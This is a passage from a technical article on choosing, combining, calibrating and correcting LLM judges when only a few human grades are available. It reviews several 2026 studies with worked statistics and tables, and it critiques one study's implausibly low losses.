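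Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all much weaker than the judges of late 2026. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The verdicts depend heavily on the margin. With a margin below 0.05, the four models they examined for this failed on every dataset but one, and with a margin above 0.3 they almost always passed. A team should therefore choose the margin before it sees the results.

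The test can pass a poor judge when nearly all the grades are the same. In one dataset, people rated the factual consistency of summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed because it also gave mostly top scores, although its correlation with the human ratings across the whole dataset was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare grades more weight in such cases. Without that correction, when failures are rare, a judge that passes every output could qualify as a replacement for people.

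The test also favors judges that compromise. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test returns the majority verdict for categories and the average for numerical scores. On the first contested bar-exam answer, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 5.5. Whichever examiner is left out, 5.5 is closer to the other two scores than that examiner's own score is, measured by root-mean-square difference. The judge therefore wins all three comparisons with a score that no examiner gave. For tasks where a minority view matters, such as recognizing offensive language, Calderon and colleagues recommend a modified version of the test that gives that view more weight.

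The test adds little to ordinary scores for choosing among candidates. Calderon and colleagues also rank judges by the average share of outputs on which each judge does at least as well as the person left out. On tasks with categories, this gave nearly the same order as accuracy against the majority vote, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.92. The test is more useful for deciding whether the chosen judge is good enough to use, which requires grades that were not used to select it.

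If a team has only one expert whose grades it trusts, it can recruit less qualified graders and test whether the judge matches the expert better than the recruits do. This test is easy to pass if the recruits grade poorly. Weak graders also make the ordinary version of the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the human graders agree with one another and to use a margin of 0.1 or less when agreement is low.

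## Combining candidates instead of choosing one

With only a few human grades, it is hard to tell which candidate is best. In the earlier example, choosing among 20 candidates using 16 grades was barely better than picking one at random. Instead of choosing one, a team can keep several evaluators and combine their verdicts, with equal weights or with weights fitted to the human grades.

### What an average can fix

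Averaging is safest for numerical grades. Let $y$ be the person's grade for an output, $s_1, \dots, s_m$ the evaluators' grades, and $\bar{s}$ their average. Then

$$(\bar{s} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(s_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(s_k - \bar{s})^2$$

The first term on the right is the evaluators' average squared error, and the second is their spread around their own average. The spread is never negative, so on every output the squared error of the average is no larger than the expected squared error of a randomly picked evaluator. If three evaluators give 2, 4 and 5 to an output that the person graded 4, their squared errors average 1.67, but the squared error of their average is only 0.11. The best evaluator may do better than the average, but finding it requires human grades, which averaging doesn't need.

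The benefit depends on how much the evaluators' errors differ. If the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging $m$ evaluators leaves this fraction of a single evaluator's error variance:

$$\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\rho$$

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this on three language-inference tasks with many human labels per item. Averaging 32 models left 44%, 34% and 36% of a single judge's variance. By the formula, averaging five would have left 54%, 45% and 47%. When Li and colleagues counted only whether each judge matched the single correct label, the 32 judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

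Grader prompts that run on the same model probably share more of their errors than 32 different models do, so averaging ten paraphrases of one prompt should help very little. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the evaluators share, such as leniency.

Including a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can therefore help. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, Li and colleagues replaced at most two. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd, yet the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A search through many panels can find gains this small by luck, so the result is only weak evidence.

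Pass-or-fail verdicts are riskier to combine, because a majority vote can be worse than its members. If 20 candidates each have a true agreement of 75% and their errors are independent, a majority vote with ties broken at random agrees with the person 99% of the time. The vote does much worse if, as in the earlier model of similar candidates, all 20 are right on 64% of the outputs and each is right on only 30% of the others. Each candidate still has a true agreement of 75%, but the vote is wrong on nearly all the hard outputs and agrees with the person only 65% of the time.

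A team that knew about the hard outputs could do much better by following unanimous verdicts and otherwise siding with the minority. This rule would be right about 99% of the time, but the team would need human grades on outputs where the evaluators disagree to discover it.

### What fitted weights cost

Weights let a good evaluator count for more, but the team has to estimate each weight from the same few grades. If the evaluators' scores are unrelated to the human grades, an ordinary regression with $d$ evaluators and $n$ grades will still appear to explain, on average, a share $d/(n-1)$ of the variation in the grades. With five evaluators and 16 grades, that is a third, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. With 80 grades, it is 6%, or a correlation of 0.25. With 17 evaluators and 16 grades, the regression can match every grade exactly even when the scores are unrelated to the grades.

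Equal weights avoid this problem. If nobody used the grades to write the evaluators or decide which to include, the score of the evaluators' plain average has no selection bias, and the team can use every grade to compute that score.

Fitted weights can still be worthwhile when there are enough labels. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 21 judges assess answers on 87 attributes, then fitted 87 weights to reference labels for each of 17 datasets without changing the judges' assessments. Accuracy rose for every judge, and the mean went from 66.5% to 72.0%. The average gain was 4.0 points without one dataset, whose labels were easy to predict from obvious differences in style.

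### How AutoMetrics combines evaluators

AutoMetrics uses a more cautious kind of regression. For each task, the system described in *AutoMetrics* works in four steps:

1. A language model writes 17 judges. Ten grade one criterion each, five have a written description of every score from 1 to 5, one has graded examples in its prompt, and one has a prompt that an optimizer rewrote.
2. The system adds a bank of 48 existing metrics, ranging from word-overlap scores to reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. A search over short descriptions of the metrics then cuts the pool to 30.
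3. A regression on the human grades ranks these 30, keeps the top five, and fits their weights again.
4. The system drops any generated judge with a negative weight and writes a report for the user.

The search in the second step often removes very few candidates. A task without reference answers has only 36 candidates, because 29 of the 48 existing metrics need a reference answer. The search drops six of those 36.

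The default set contains no generated programs. When Ryan and colleagues compared ways to generate evaluators with Qwen3-32B, Python programs had an average correlation of 0.16 with human grades, compared with 0.28 for single-criterion judges and 0.32 for judges with graded examples. Their results for the medical summaries from EvalGen are identical to those for the product descriptions in every column and for both judge models, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

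The regression is partial least squares with one component. Let $X$ hold the metrics' scores, rescaled so that each metric has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $y$ hold the human grades. The method finds the weights

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

and then predicts the grades from the combined score $t = Xw^{*}$:

$$\hat{y} = t\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{t^{\top}y}{t^{\top}t}$$

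At the maximum, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the human grades. Keeping the five largest weights therefore means keeping the five metrics with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. Because the method doesn't estimate what each metric adds to the others, its weights are much more stable than those of an ordinary regression when there are few grades.

The drawback is that near copies each get full weight. In Ryan and colleagues' travel-plan example, the two most heavily weighted judges both assess local culture and together account for 43% of the total weight.

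The final weights are often nearly equal. In the sentence simplification example, the largest is 6% bigger than the smallest in absolute value. The human grades therefore mainly determine which five metrics are kept, and the result is close to a plain average of those five. Selection bias still affects this choice. The judge with graded examples also has an unfair advantage, because its prompt contains some of the grades used in the regression. Neither problem inflates the reported results, because they come from separate test data.

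### Results on five tasks

Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with a plain judge that had the instructions written for the human graders. They used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, both far weaker than the judges of late 2026. The scores below are Kendall rank correlations with human grades, with 95% intervals over five runs:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, plain judge | GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics | Qwen3-32B, plain judge | Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics |
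|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.272 ± 0.02 | 0.321 ± 0.04 | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.324 ± 0.01 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.334 ± 0.06 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.382 ± 0.05 |
| Code completion | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.160 ± 0.00 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.145 ± 0.00 |
| Travel planning | 0.199 ± 0.13 | −0.034 ± 0.17 | 0.276 ± 0.19 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

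AutoMetrics had the higher correlation in nine of the ten comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, though, only the gain on code completion was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The correlations were also low, especially for code, where the human signal was whether a programmer accepted a suggestion.

The headline claim in *AutoMetrics* is an improvement of up to 33.4% over a plain judge, on the product description task. But the table implies a gain on that task of 40% with Qwen3-32B and 107% with GPT-4o-mini. The 33.4% figure resembles the correlation of 0.334 obtained with GPT-4o-mini, which may be a coincidence. The correlations are a better guide than percentage gains, which can look impressive when the baseline is very low. For example, the gain for code completion with Qwen3-32B would be 480%.

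The plain judge had little guidance on the tasks where AutoMetrics gained most. For product descriptions, its whole instruction was "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?" For code, it only had to say whether it would accept the edit. For simplification and chatbot helpfulness, the instruction described what different scores meant, and Qwen3-32B gained only 0.022 and 0.008 from AutoMetrics. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the judge what to look for.

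Another baseline supports this for code. DnA-Eval has a language model choose three criteria and their weights without any human grades. With GPT-4o-mini, its correlation on code completion was 0.152, almost as high as AutoMetrics' 0.160. Its correlation on product descriptions was only 0.174, so the human grades seem to have mattered more there.

On travel planning with GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics had a correlation of −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the plain judge. Validation results would not have warned a user of this failure, since single generated judges of several kinds, also using GPT-4o-mini, had average correlations of 0.40 to 0.51 on validation data. But the dataset has just 72 travel plans, with only 37 used for training and 35 left for validation and testing together. A rank correlation on all 35 would have a standard error of at least 0.1, and the test set is only part of them,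 so its error is larger. The intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty, because they only measure variation between runs on the same test data. Chance in which plans ended up in the test set may therefore partly explain both this failure and the success with Qwen3-32B on the same plans.

### One metric, five metrics and weak metrics

Ryan and colleagues also tested how much the combination itself contributes. Keeping one metric instead of five turns the procedure into ordinary selection of the top scorer, with correlation as the score. They compared the versions on development data with Qwen3-32B:

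| Task | Top metric only | Five metrics | Five metrics, generated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.232 ± 0.08 | 0.275 ± 0.02 | 0.276 ± 0.03 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.393 ± 0.00 | 0.387 ± 0.00 | 0.308 ± 0.01 |
| Product descriptions | 0.353 ± 0.23 | 0.474 ± 0.03 | 0.503 ± 0.03 |
| Code completion | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.132 ± 0.00 |
| Travel planning | 0.356 ± 0.00 | 0.329 ± 0.02 | 0.433 ± 0.04 |

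Combining five metrics helped most clearly on product descriptions, where the average correlation rose from 0.353 to 0.474 and the interval shrank from ±0.23 to ±0.03. With an interval of ±0.23 over five runs, single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.2, so a team that ran the selection once could have ended up with a good evaluator or a poor one. Combining the metrics removed most of that risk. On chatbot helpfulness and travel planning, the single metric did slightly better than the five combined.

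Using more than five metrics made little difference. With 20, the correlation was 0.498 on product descriptions and 0.268 on simplification. This fits the earlier formula, in which most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few evaluators.

Adding weak metrics does harm when there are few grades. Adding the bank of existing metrics lowered the correlation from 0.503 to 0.474 on product descriptions, which had 57 training grades, and from 0.433 to 0.329 on travel planning. This is probably because useless metrics can look good by chance. If 30 independent metrics had no relation to the grades, the strongest correlation on 37 outputs would typically be nearly 0.4, positive or negative. On the much larger chatbot dataset, adding the bank raised the correlation from 0.308 to 0.387.

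Ryan and colleagues varied the number of training grades from 5 up to 160 or 640 on three tasks, and performance levelled off near 80 on all three. Results with fewer grades varied widely between runs. For code completion with 10 or 20 grades, generated judges alone did better than the full pool, so the system leaves out the bank by default when a user has fewer than 80 grades. Going beyond 80 did little for this particular method even on code, where its correlation stayed low, so the plateau doesn't mean that 80 grades produce a good evaluator. The 80 also exclude any grades used to test the result.

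In the main experiment with Qwen3-32B, 103 of the 125 metrics the system kept were generated, and 20 of the other 22 were reward models. A team could therefore skip most of the bank without losing much. It should also repeat the procedure when it changes the judge model, because Ryan and colleagues found that metrics generated with one model did worse when run on another.

Even a weak combination can help improve a system. In a test with an airline assistant, AutoMetrics used 200 attempts at 25 tasks, with each attempt's known success or failure in place of human grades. It produced a combination of three judges whose rank correlation with success was only 0.25. An optimizer that used this combination to rewrite the assistant's prompt raised the success rate on 25 other tasks from 60% to 72%. Using the true success signal instead raised it to 68%, which is only one task fewer.

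### Why extra judges cannot hurt in theory

AutoMetrics drops most of its candidates. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) instead recommends keeping nearly all candidates and using the labels to calibrate the combined score, which means adjusting it so that it works as a probability. When a calibrated evaluator gives a probability of 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time.

The argument starts from an ideal calibrator. Let $Y$ be the correct verdict, coded as 0 or 1, and let $X_S$ be the verdicts of a set $S$ of judges. For every possible pattern of verdicts, the ideal calibrator gives the true probability that $Y = 1$. If a larger set $T$ contains all the judges in $S$, then

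$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_T)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_S)\right]$$

Each side is the expected squared error of the ideal calibrator using that set of judges. An added judge improves the calibrator's probabilities if it is informative and otherwise leaves them unchanged. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the calibrator can reverse its verdicts. Li proves the result for judges with independent errors, but *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* proves the version for squared error without that assumption.

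A team with 20 to 100 labels is far from this ideal. Five pass-or-fail judges can produce 32 patterns of verdicts, so 100 labels provide an average of about three per pattern. With 38 judges, there are about 275 billion patterns. A practical calibrator therefore has to make simplifying assumptions, and an extra judge can then make its predictions worse. With 20 labels, the measured accuracy of a judge whose true accuracy is 30% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the team can't easily tell whether to reverse that judge's verdicts or ignore them.

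Li simplifies by giving each judge a single weight. A judge that was right on $r$ labels and wrong on $w$ has a weight of $\ln\frac{r+1}{w+1}$. The weighted verdicts add up to a raw probability $p$, and a curve with three fitted numbers corrects it:

$$g(p) = \sigma\left(a\ln p + b\ln(1-p) + c\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This correction is called beta calibration.

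### An implausibly low loss

The experiments use four benchmarks in which judges compare two answers and one answer is known to be better. Li fitted the weights and the curve on half of the pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The score is log loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the correct answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69.

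| Benchmark | Judges | Accuracy of all judges before calibration | Loss after calibration, five most accurate judges | Loss after calibration, all judges | Accuracy implied by the loss for all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 73.9% | 0.019 | 0.016 | at least 97.7% |
| RewardBench | 104 | 93.6% | 0.007 | 0.006 | at least 99.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 84.2% | 0.013 | 0.006 | at least 99.1% |
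| LLMBar | 53 | – | 0.014 | 0.012 | at least 98.3% |

Keeping every judge appears to perform best on all four benchmarks. The last column is a simple check on the losses. A wrong call gives the correct answer a probability of at most 50%, so its loss is at least $\ln 2 = 0.69$. With an average loss of 0.016, at most 0.016/0.69 = 2.3% of calls can be wrong, even if every correct call has zero loss.

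On JudgeBench, calibration would thus have to raise accuracy from 73.9% to at least 97.7%. An appendix to the paper reports an even larger increase, from 74.1% to 99.9%. The benchmark's original 32 judges range in accuracy from 54% to 84%. The best frontier model of April 2026 was right on 96.4% of the same 350 items in the tests by Norman and colleagues.

Calibration normally can't do this. The curve changes how confident the panel is but, apart from a few reorderings, keeps the pairs in the same order. It can affect accuracy only by moving the cutoff at which the panel prefers the first answer. If the correct answer comes first as often as it comes second, moving the cutoff fixes some errors and creates others.

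However, if the correct answer always has the same label, moving the cutoff can fix every error. Suppose the correct answer is always "first" and the panel's score is above 50% for 259 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, so its accuracy is 74%. A curve that raises every score above 50% makes the panel right on all 350 pairs without using any information from the judges.

Several details suggest this happened. RewardBench pairs a "chosen" answer with a "rejected" one, so the correct answer is always in the same position unless someone shuffles them. For the judges that Li added to the benchmarks, the software showed the answers in random order but then scored each verdict as correct or incorrect. If it used those scores as the judges' votes, "correct" became the right label for every pair.

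The strongest evidence comes from two of the more flexible calibration curves, which had a loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. That is the lowest possible loss because the software limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. Li attributes this to memorizing the calibration labels, but memorizing the labels for one half of the pairs wouldn't produce perfect forecasts for the other half.

An appendix also notes that these curves merge different raw scores, which makes their rank correlation with the raw scores undefined. The correlation is undefined when a curve gives every pair the same probability. A constant forecast can have a loss of 0.001 only if every test pair has the same correct label. One exception among the 175 JudgeBench test pairs would raise the loss to about 0.04.

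Li ran a check with random labels, and the loss rose to between 0.70 and 0.75, as it should, so a leak of the test labels is unlikely. The check can't detect a constant label, because random labels remove the constant.

The claim that about 30 labels are enough has a similar problem. On JudgeBench, the loss falls from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. But with 20 labels, beta calibration has the same loss to three decimals as temperature scaling, a simpler method, on all four benchmarks. The software probably switches to temperature scaling when it has too few labels. If so, the sudden improvement at 30 comes from the change of method and doesn't establish how many labels a team needs.

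### What remains of the case for keeping every judge

The theorem and the results that treat the two answers symmetrically are unaffected. Those results mostly favor the smaller panel. Before calibration, the three most accurate judges were right on 80.3% of the JudgeBench pairs, compared with 73.9% for all 38. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.7% and 93.6%.

The full JudgeBench panel also had a log loss of 1.22, much worse than always answering 50%, because the weights treat judges with similar errors as independent. Temperature scaling, which makes all forecasts more or less confident without changing the preferred answer, lowered the loss to 0.545. The top three judges had a loss of 0.501 without calibration. On RewardBench, the loss was 0.229 for the full panel after temperature scaling and 0.200 for the top three without calibration.

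Someone could repair the main experiment by swapping the two answers in a random half of the pairs, reversing the verdicts and labels to match, and running it again. A team that calibrates its own evaluators should also compare them with a constant forecast. For the 84 medical summaries, 27 of which are bad, always giving a 32% chance of "bad" has a log loss of 0.63. Only a lower log loss on held-out grades would show that a calibrated panel's judges contribute anything.

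*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* reports more believable results. It used five to seven judges or automatic checks per task, mostly small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and averaged over ten random splits. These are the squared errors of the forecasts on test data:

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Judges added only if they help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of math reasoning | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
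| Code that may fit only the public tests | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Safety of answers to harmful requests | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.109 |
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.188 |
| Answer preferences (RewardBench) | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.232 | 0.246 | 0.232 |
| Summary quality | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Competition math | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.068 |

Using all the judges beat the best single judge on five tasks and lost on three. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the study had to estimate the probabilities from limited labels. On LLMBar, the full panel gave better probabilities but was slightly less accurate than the best single judge (66.9% against 68.2%), so the right choice can depend on whether a team needs probabilities or verdicts. The panel's accuracy is also far below the 98% or more that the loss values in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*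 imply for the same benchmark, although the two studies used different judges.

The method in the last column is a compromise between using one judge and using the full panel. It starts with no judges and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces squared error on a validation set, as long as the reduction exceeds 0.005. It can also use a judge for only one kind of input. It did at least as well as the best single judge on all eight tasks, and it stopped after one judge on the two tasks where the full panel did worst relative to the best single judge.

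This rule needs more grades than many teams have. If the difference in squared error between two panels has a standard deviation of 0.1 across outputs, its average over 20 validation grades has a standard error of 0.022, more than four times the threshold. About 1,600 grades would reduce the standard error to half the threshold. With only tens of grades, a plain average of a few evaluators that check different things is easier to justify than a panel built this way.

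## Whether selection beats a simple default

Selection uses up human grades that a team could spend in other ways. Five simpler approaches are worth comparing with it:

- **Random candidate:** use any one of the generated evaluators and ignore the grades.
- **Default evaluator:** give a judge the human graders' instructions, and use the grades only to measure it.
- **Grades as examples:** show the grades to one judge, or to the model that writes one evaluator.
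- **Corrected judge:** use the grades to estimate how often one judge errs, and adjust its pass rate accordingly.
- **Human grades alone:** report the share of graded outputs that the person called good.

A corrected judge gives only a pass rate for the whole system, and so do the human grades alone. A pass rate is enough to compare two versions of a pipeline, but not to block individual bad outputs. The evidence on these alternatives comes from separate experiments, which rarely gave every method the same number of grades.

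### A random candidate

In the earlier pool with one better candidate among 20, choosing with 16 grades gained only 1.5 points over a random pick. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, found a similar result with real prompts. They tested how well nine models, ranging from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-3, recalled 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with an average of 12 prompts for each type.

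The researchers used five labelled examples to choose among the prompts. They put four in a prompt, checked how much probability the model gave to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been left out once. With the largest GPT-3 model, this procedure found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Across the models, it closed 20% to 40% of the accuracy gap between the average prompt and the best one.

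The gain was also unreliable. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time, and there was a 27% chance of losing about 13% in accuracy. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement, which is surprising because more labels should make the choice easier. One possible reason is that the extra examples also went into the prompt and may have made its wording matter less.

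Perez and colleagues found the same problem with training settings. When they used 32 examples to choose among 16 combinations of settings for a small model, the chosen combinations scored 73.0 on average, compared with 73.9 for all combinations and 77.2 for the best ones.

These results are old and concern answering questions, not grading. Models from 2021 were far more sensitive to wording than current judges are, so a random paraphrase is a safer choice now. Later work on judges hasn't shown that selection reliably raises accuracy either. The best of the 4,480 judges that Salinas and colleagues searched only matched an existing judge, though at a lower cost.

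### A rubric written by hand

An experiment in *SPLICE* (November 2026) compared generated rubrics with a hand-written one. Six judge models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Opus 4.6, rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as correctness and coherence. The human ratings came from the public dataset HelpSteer2.

In the best-of-N method, a model wrote up to 15 new versions of the rubric without any feedback, and the software kept the one that agreed best with people on 400 graded answers. The iterative methods also showed a model how the current rubric had performed on a batch of 64 graded answers, then had it rewrite the rubric, and repeated this. Greedy search kept one rubric per round and beam search kept several. Elitist beam search also let rubrics from earlier rounds survive. The scores are Spearman correlations with the human ratings, averaged over the five qualities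 and six models:

| Rubric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.555 |
| One sampled rubric | 0.476 |
| Best of 3 | 0.506 |
| Best of 5 | 0.546 |
| Best of 10 | 0.484 |
| Best of 15 | 0.518 |
| Greedy search | 0.610 |
| Beam search | 0.673 |
| Elitist beam search | 0.674 |

Every best-of-N result is below the hand-written rubric's score, partly because the candidate pool did not include the rubric. If it had, the winner could not have scored below the rubric on the same 400 answers. A team that selects among generated evaluators should therefore always include its default as a candidate.

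The shortfall is also uncertain. The best-of-N scores had a standard deviation of 0.166 across judge models, so an average over six models has a standard error of about 0.07. The dip from best of 5 to best of 10 must be noise, because the software chose rubrics by the same scores that the table reports, and the expected maximum of those scores can't fall when the pool grows.

Selection showed no gain over the hand-written rubric even with 400 grades, 25 times as many as EvalGen used. With that many grades, the choice among evaluators should have been fairly reliable, so the problem was probably the pool of candidate evaluators.

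Iterative search did much better. The standard deviation across judge models was 0.110 for greedy search, 0.033 for beam search and 0.046 for elitist beam search. The scores are somewhat inflated, because each search chose which rubrics to keep using the same 400 answers it was scored on. But a correlation of 0.55 on 400 answers has a standard error of no more than about 0.04, so the highest-scoring of 40 equally good rubrics would typically score at most 0.08 too high. Elitist beam search gained 0.12 over the hand-written rubric, so at least part of its gain is probably real.

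The methods compared didn't use the same number of labels, since the iterative ones also used graded answers for feedback. The comparison also doesn't show that such a search would work with 16 or even 100 grades.

The search added general rules. Under the best rubric, the judge was not to treat simple language or brevity as faults or lower the overall score for them. Before giving a 3, it had to look for a specific claim that was clearly wrong and central to the answer, and give a 4 if it found none. A person who had read a few dozen of the judge's mistakes might have written similar rules, but the experiment didn't test this. A default is harder to beat when more effort has gone into it. AutoMetrics, for example, gained most over a plain judge on tasks where that judge had almost no instructions.

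### Grades as examples

Human grades can show an evaluator where a person sets the cutoffs between grades. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues tested this on search results in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026). Their method, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three Python programs for each search topic. Each program grades every document for relevance, and the method averages the three grades and rounds down, without selecting among the programs.

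The human grades came from trained assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for seven public test collections. In one version of the method, Opus 5.5 also saw up to 16 graded documents from the topic. The researchers gave the same 16 to a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge and measured agreement on other documents. The scores are Krippendorff's alpha:

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet 5.5, no labels | Sonnet 5.5, 16 labels |
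|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.626 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.496 | 0.531 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.635 | 0.713 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.549 | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.490 | 0.607 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.679 | 0.678 |

On the first three collections, which the researchers also used to develop and pilot the method, 16 labels raised the programs' alpha by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade from 0 to 3. The guidelines define each grade in general terms, but a few examples show how strictly the assessors applied those definitions.

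The Sonnet judge gained less from the same labels, between −0.01 and 0.08. Agichtein and colleagues treat differences below 0.04 as ties when the figures come from separate single runs, as some of these do. They suggest that the programs benefit more because the writer turns the labels into explicit rules that apply to every document in the same way. So the large gains may not carry over to a grader prompt that contains examples.

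The researchers made the task easier by using the human grades to pick examples of every grade, which a team can't do before grading. When they instead used the three documents that a standard keyword search ranked highest, alpha changed by at most 0.031. Getting examples of every grade is less of a problem with pass-or-fail grades that aren't too lopsided. For example, a random sample of 16 medical summaries would almost always include both good and bad ones.

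Other uses of the labels worked less well. On all seven collections, a classifier trained on the same 16 labels agreed less with the assessors than the programs did. The researchers also tried four ways of correcting the programs based on labelled errors, but none raised agreement on new documents. They didn't use the 16 labels to choose among several programs, so the study doesn't directly compare using labels as examples with using them for selection.

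If the first few examples bring most of the benefit, as they did here, a team with 16 graded examples could put four in the prompt and use the other 12 to check the result.

### Correcting one judge's pass rate

A team that needs only the pass rate $\theta$, the true share of good outputs, can use an imperfect judge and correct for the judge's errors. The correction usually uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (one minus its false failure rate) and its specificity $q_0$ (its coverage).

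The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good outputs and wrongly passes a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so its overall pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected pass rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's J, so no correction can rescue a coin flip.

Take the lenient and strict prompts for personal data, and suppose their rates on the 16 graded summaries are exactly right. The lenient prompt has $q_0$ = 0.4 and $q_1$ = 1, and the strict one has $q_0$ = 0.8 and $q_1$ = 0.73. On a large batch of new summaries, the lenient prompt passes 88% and the strict one 57%. The corrected rates are

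$$\frac{0.88 + 0.4 - 1}{0.4 + 1 - 1} = 0.70 \qquad \frac{0.57 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.73 - 1} = 0.70$$

The two prompts now give the same answer, although their raw pass rates differ by 31 points. When the error rates are known, the team's choice of prompt matters much less.

In practice, the team has to estimate the error rates from a few grades. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With $m_0$ bad and $m_1$ good graded outputs, and so many judged outputs that $p$ is practically exact, the variance of the corrected rate is

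$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

For the strict prompt, with 5 bad and 11 good summaries, this gives a standard error of about 21 points. If the team ignored the judge and reported the share of good summaries among the 16 human grades, the standard error would be 11 points. The correction makes the estimate less precise here, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

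Lee and colleagues worked out that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and there are many human grades, the corrected judge can beat the human grades only if both rates are above about 85%. At 90%, it does so for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

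The formula also assumes that the error rates come from grades that played no part in choosing the judge. Suppose the judge is the winner from the earlier pool of 20 equal candidates. It matches 93% of the 16 grades, but its true agreement is only 75%. For simplicity, let its sensitivity and specificity both equal its agreement. If 90% of new outputs are good, it passes 70% of them. The true error rates would correct this to 90%, but the inflated ones give

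$$\frac{0.70 + 0.93 - 1}{0.93 + 0.93 - 1} = 0.73$$

The judge seems to make few errors, so the formula corrects very little and understates the standard error. Running the judge on more outputs doesn't help, because the mistake is in the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. To estimate them, the team needs grades it didn't use to select the judge, whereas with a default judge it can use every grade it has.

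The correction still works if the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where several other estimators became biased. But sensitivity and specificity can change too, as an evaluator's coverage did in the earlier medical example after the team fixed most of the leaks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that uses limits on the judge's error rates, which can differ between kinds of output.

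### How many human grades a judge can save

Another way to combine human and judge verdicts is to start from the judge's pass rate on many outputs and add the average difference between the person and the judge on the graded ones. This is called prediction-powered inference. With $N$ judged outputs and $n$ graded ones, where $s$ is the person's verdict (1 for good, 0 for bad) and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's, the estimate is

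$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

A weighted average of this estimate and the human grades alone is, with the best weight, never less precise than the human grades alone. The plain correction has no such protection. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human grade becomes worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

grades, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the person's. But unlike the plain correction, this method needs graded outputs with the same share of good ones as the outputs in use. With few grades, the team can also only guess the best weight.

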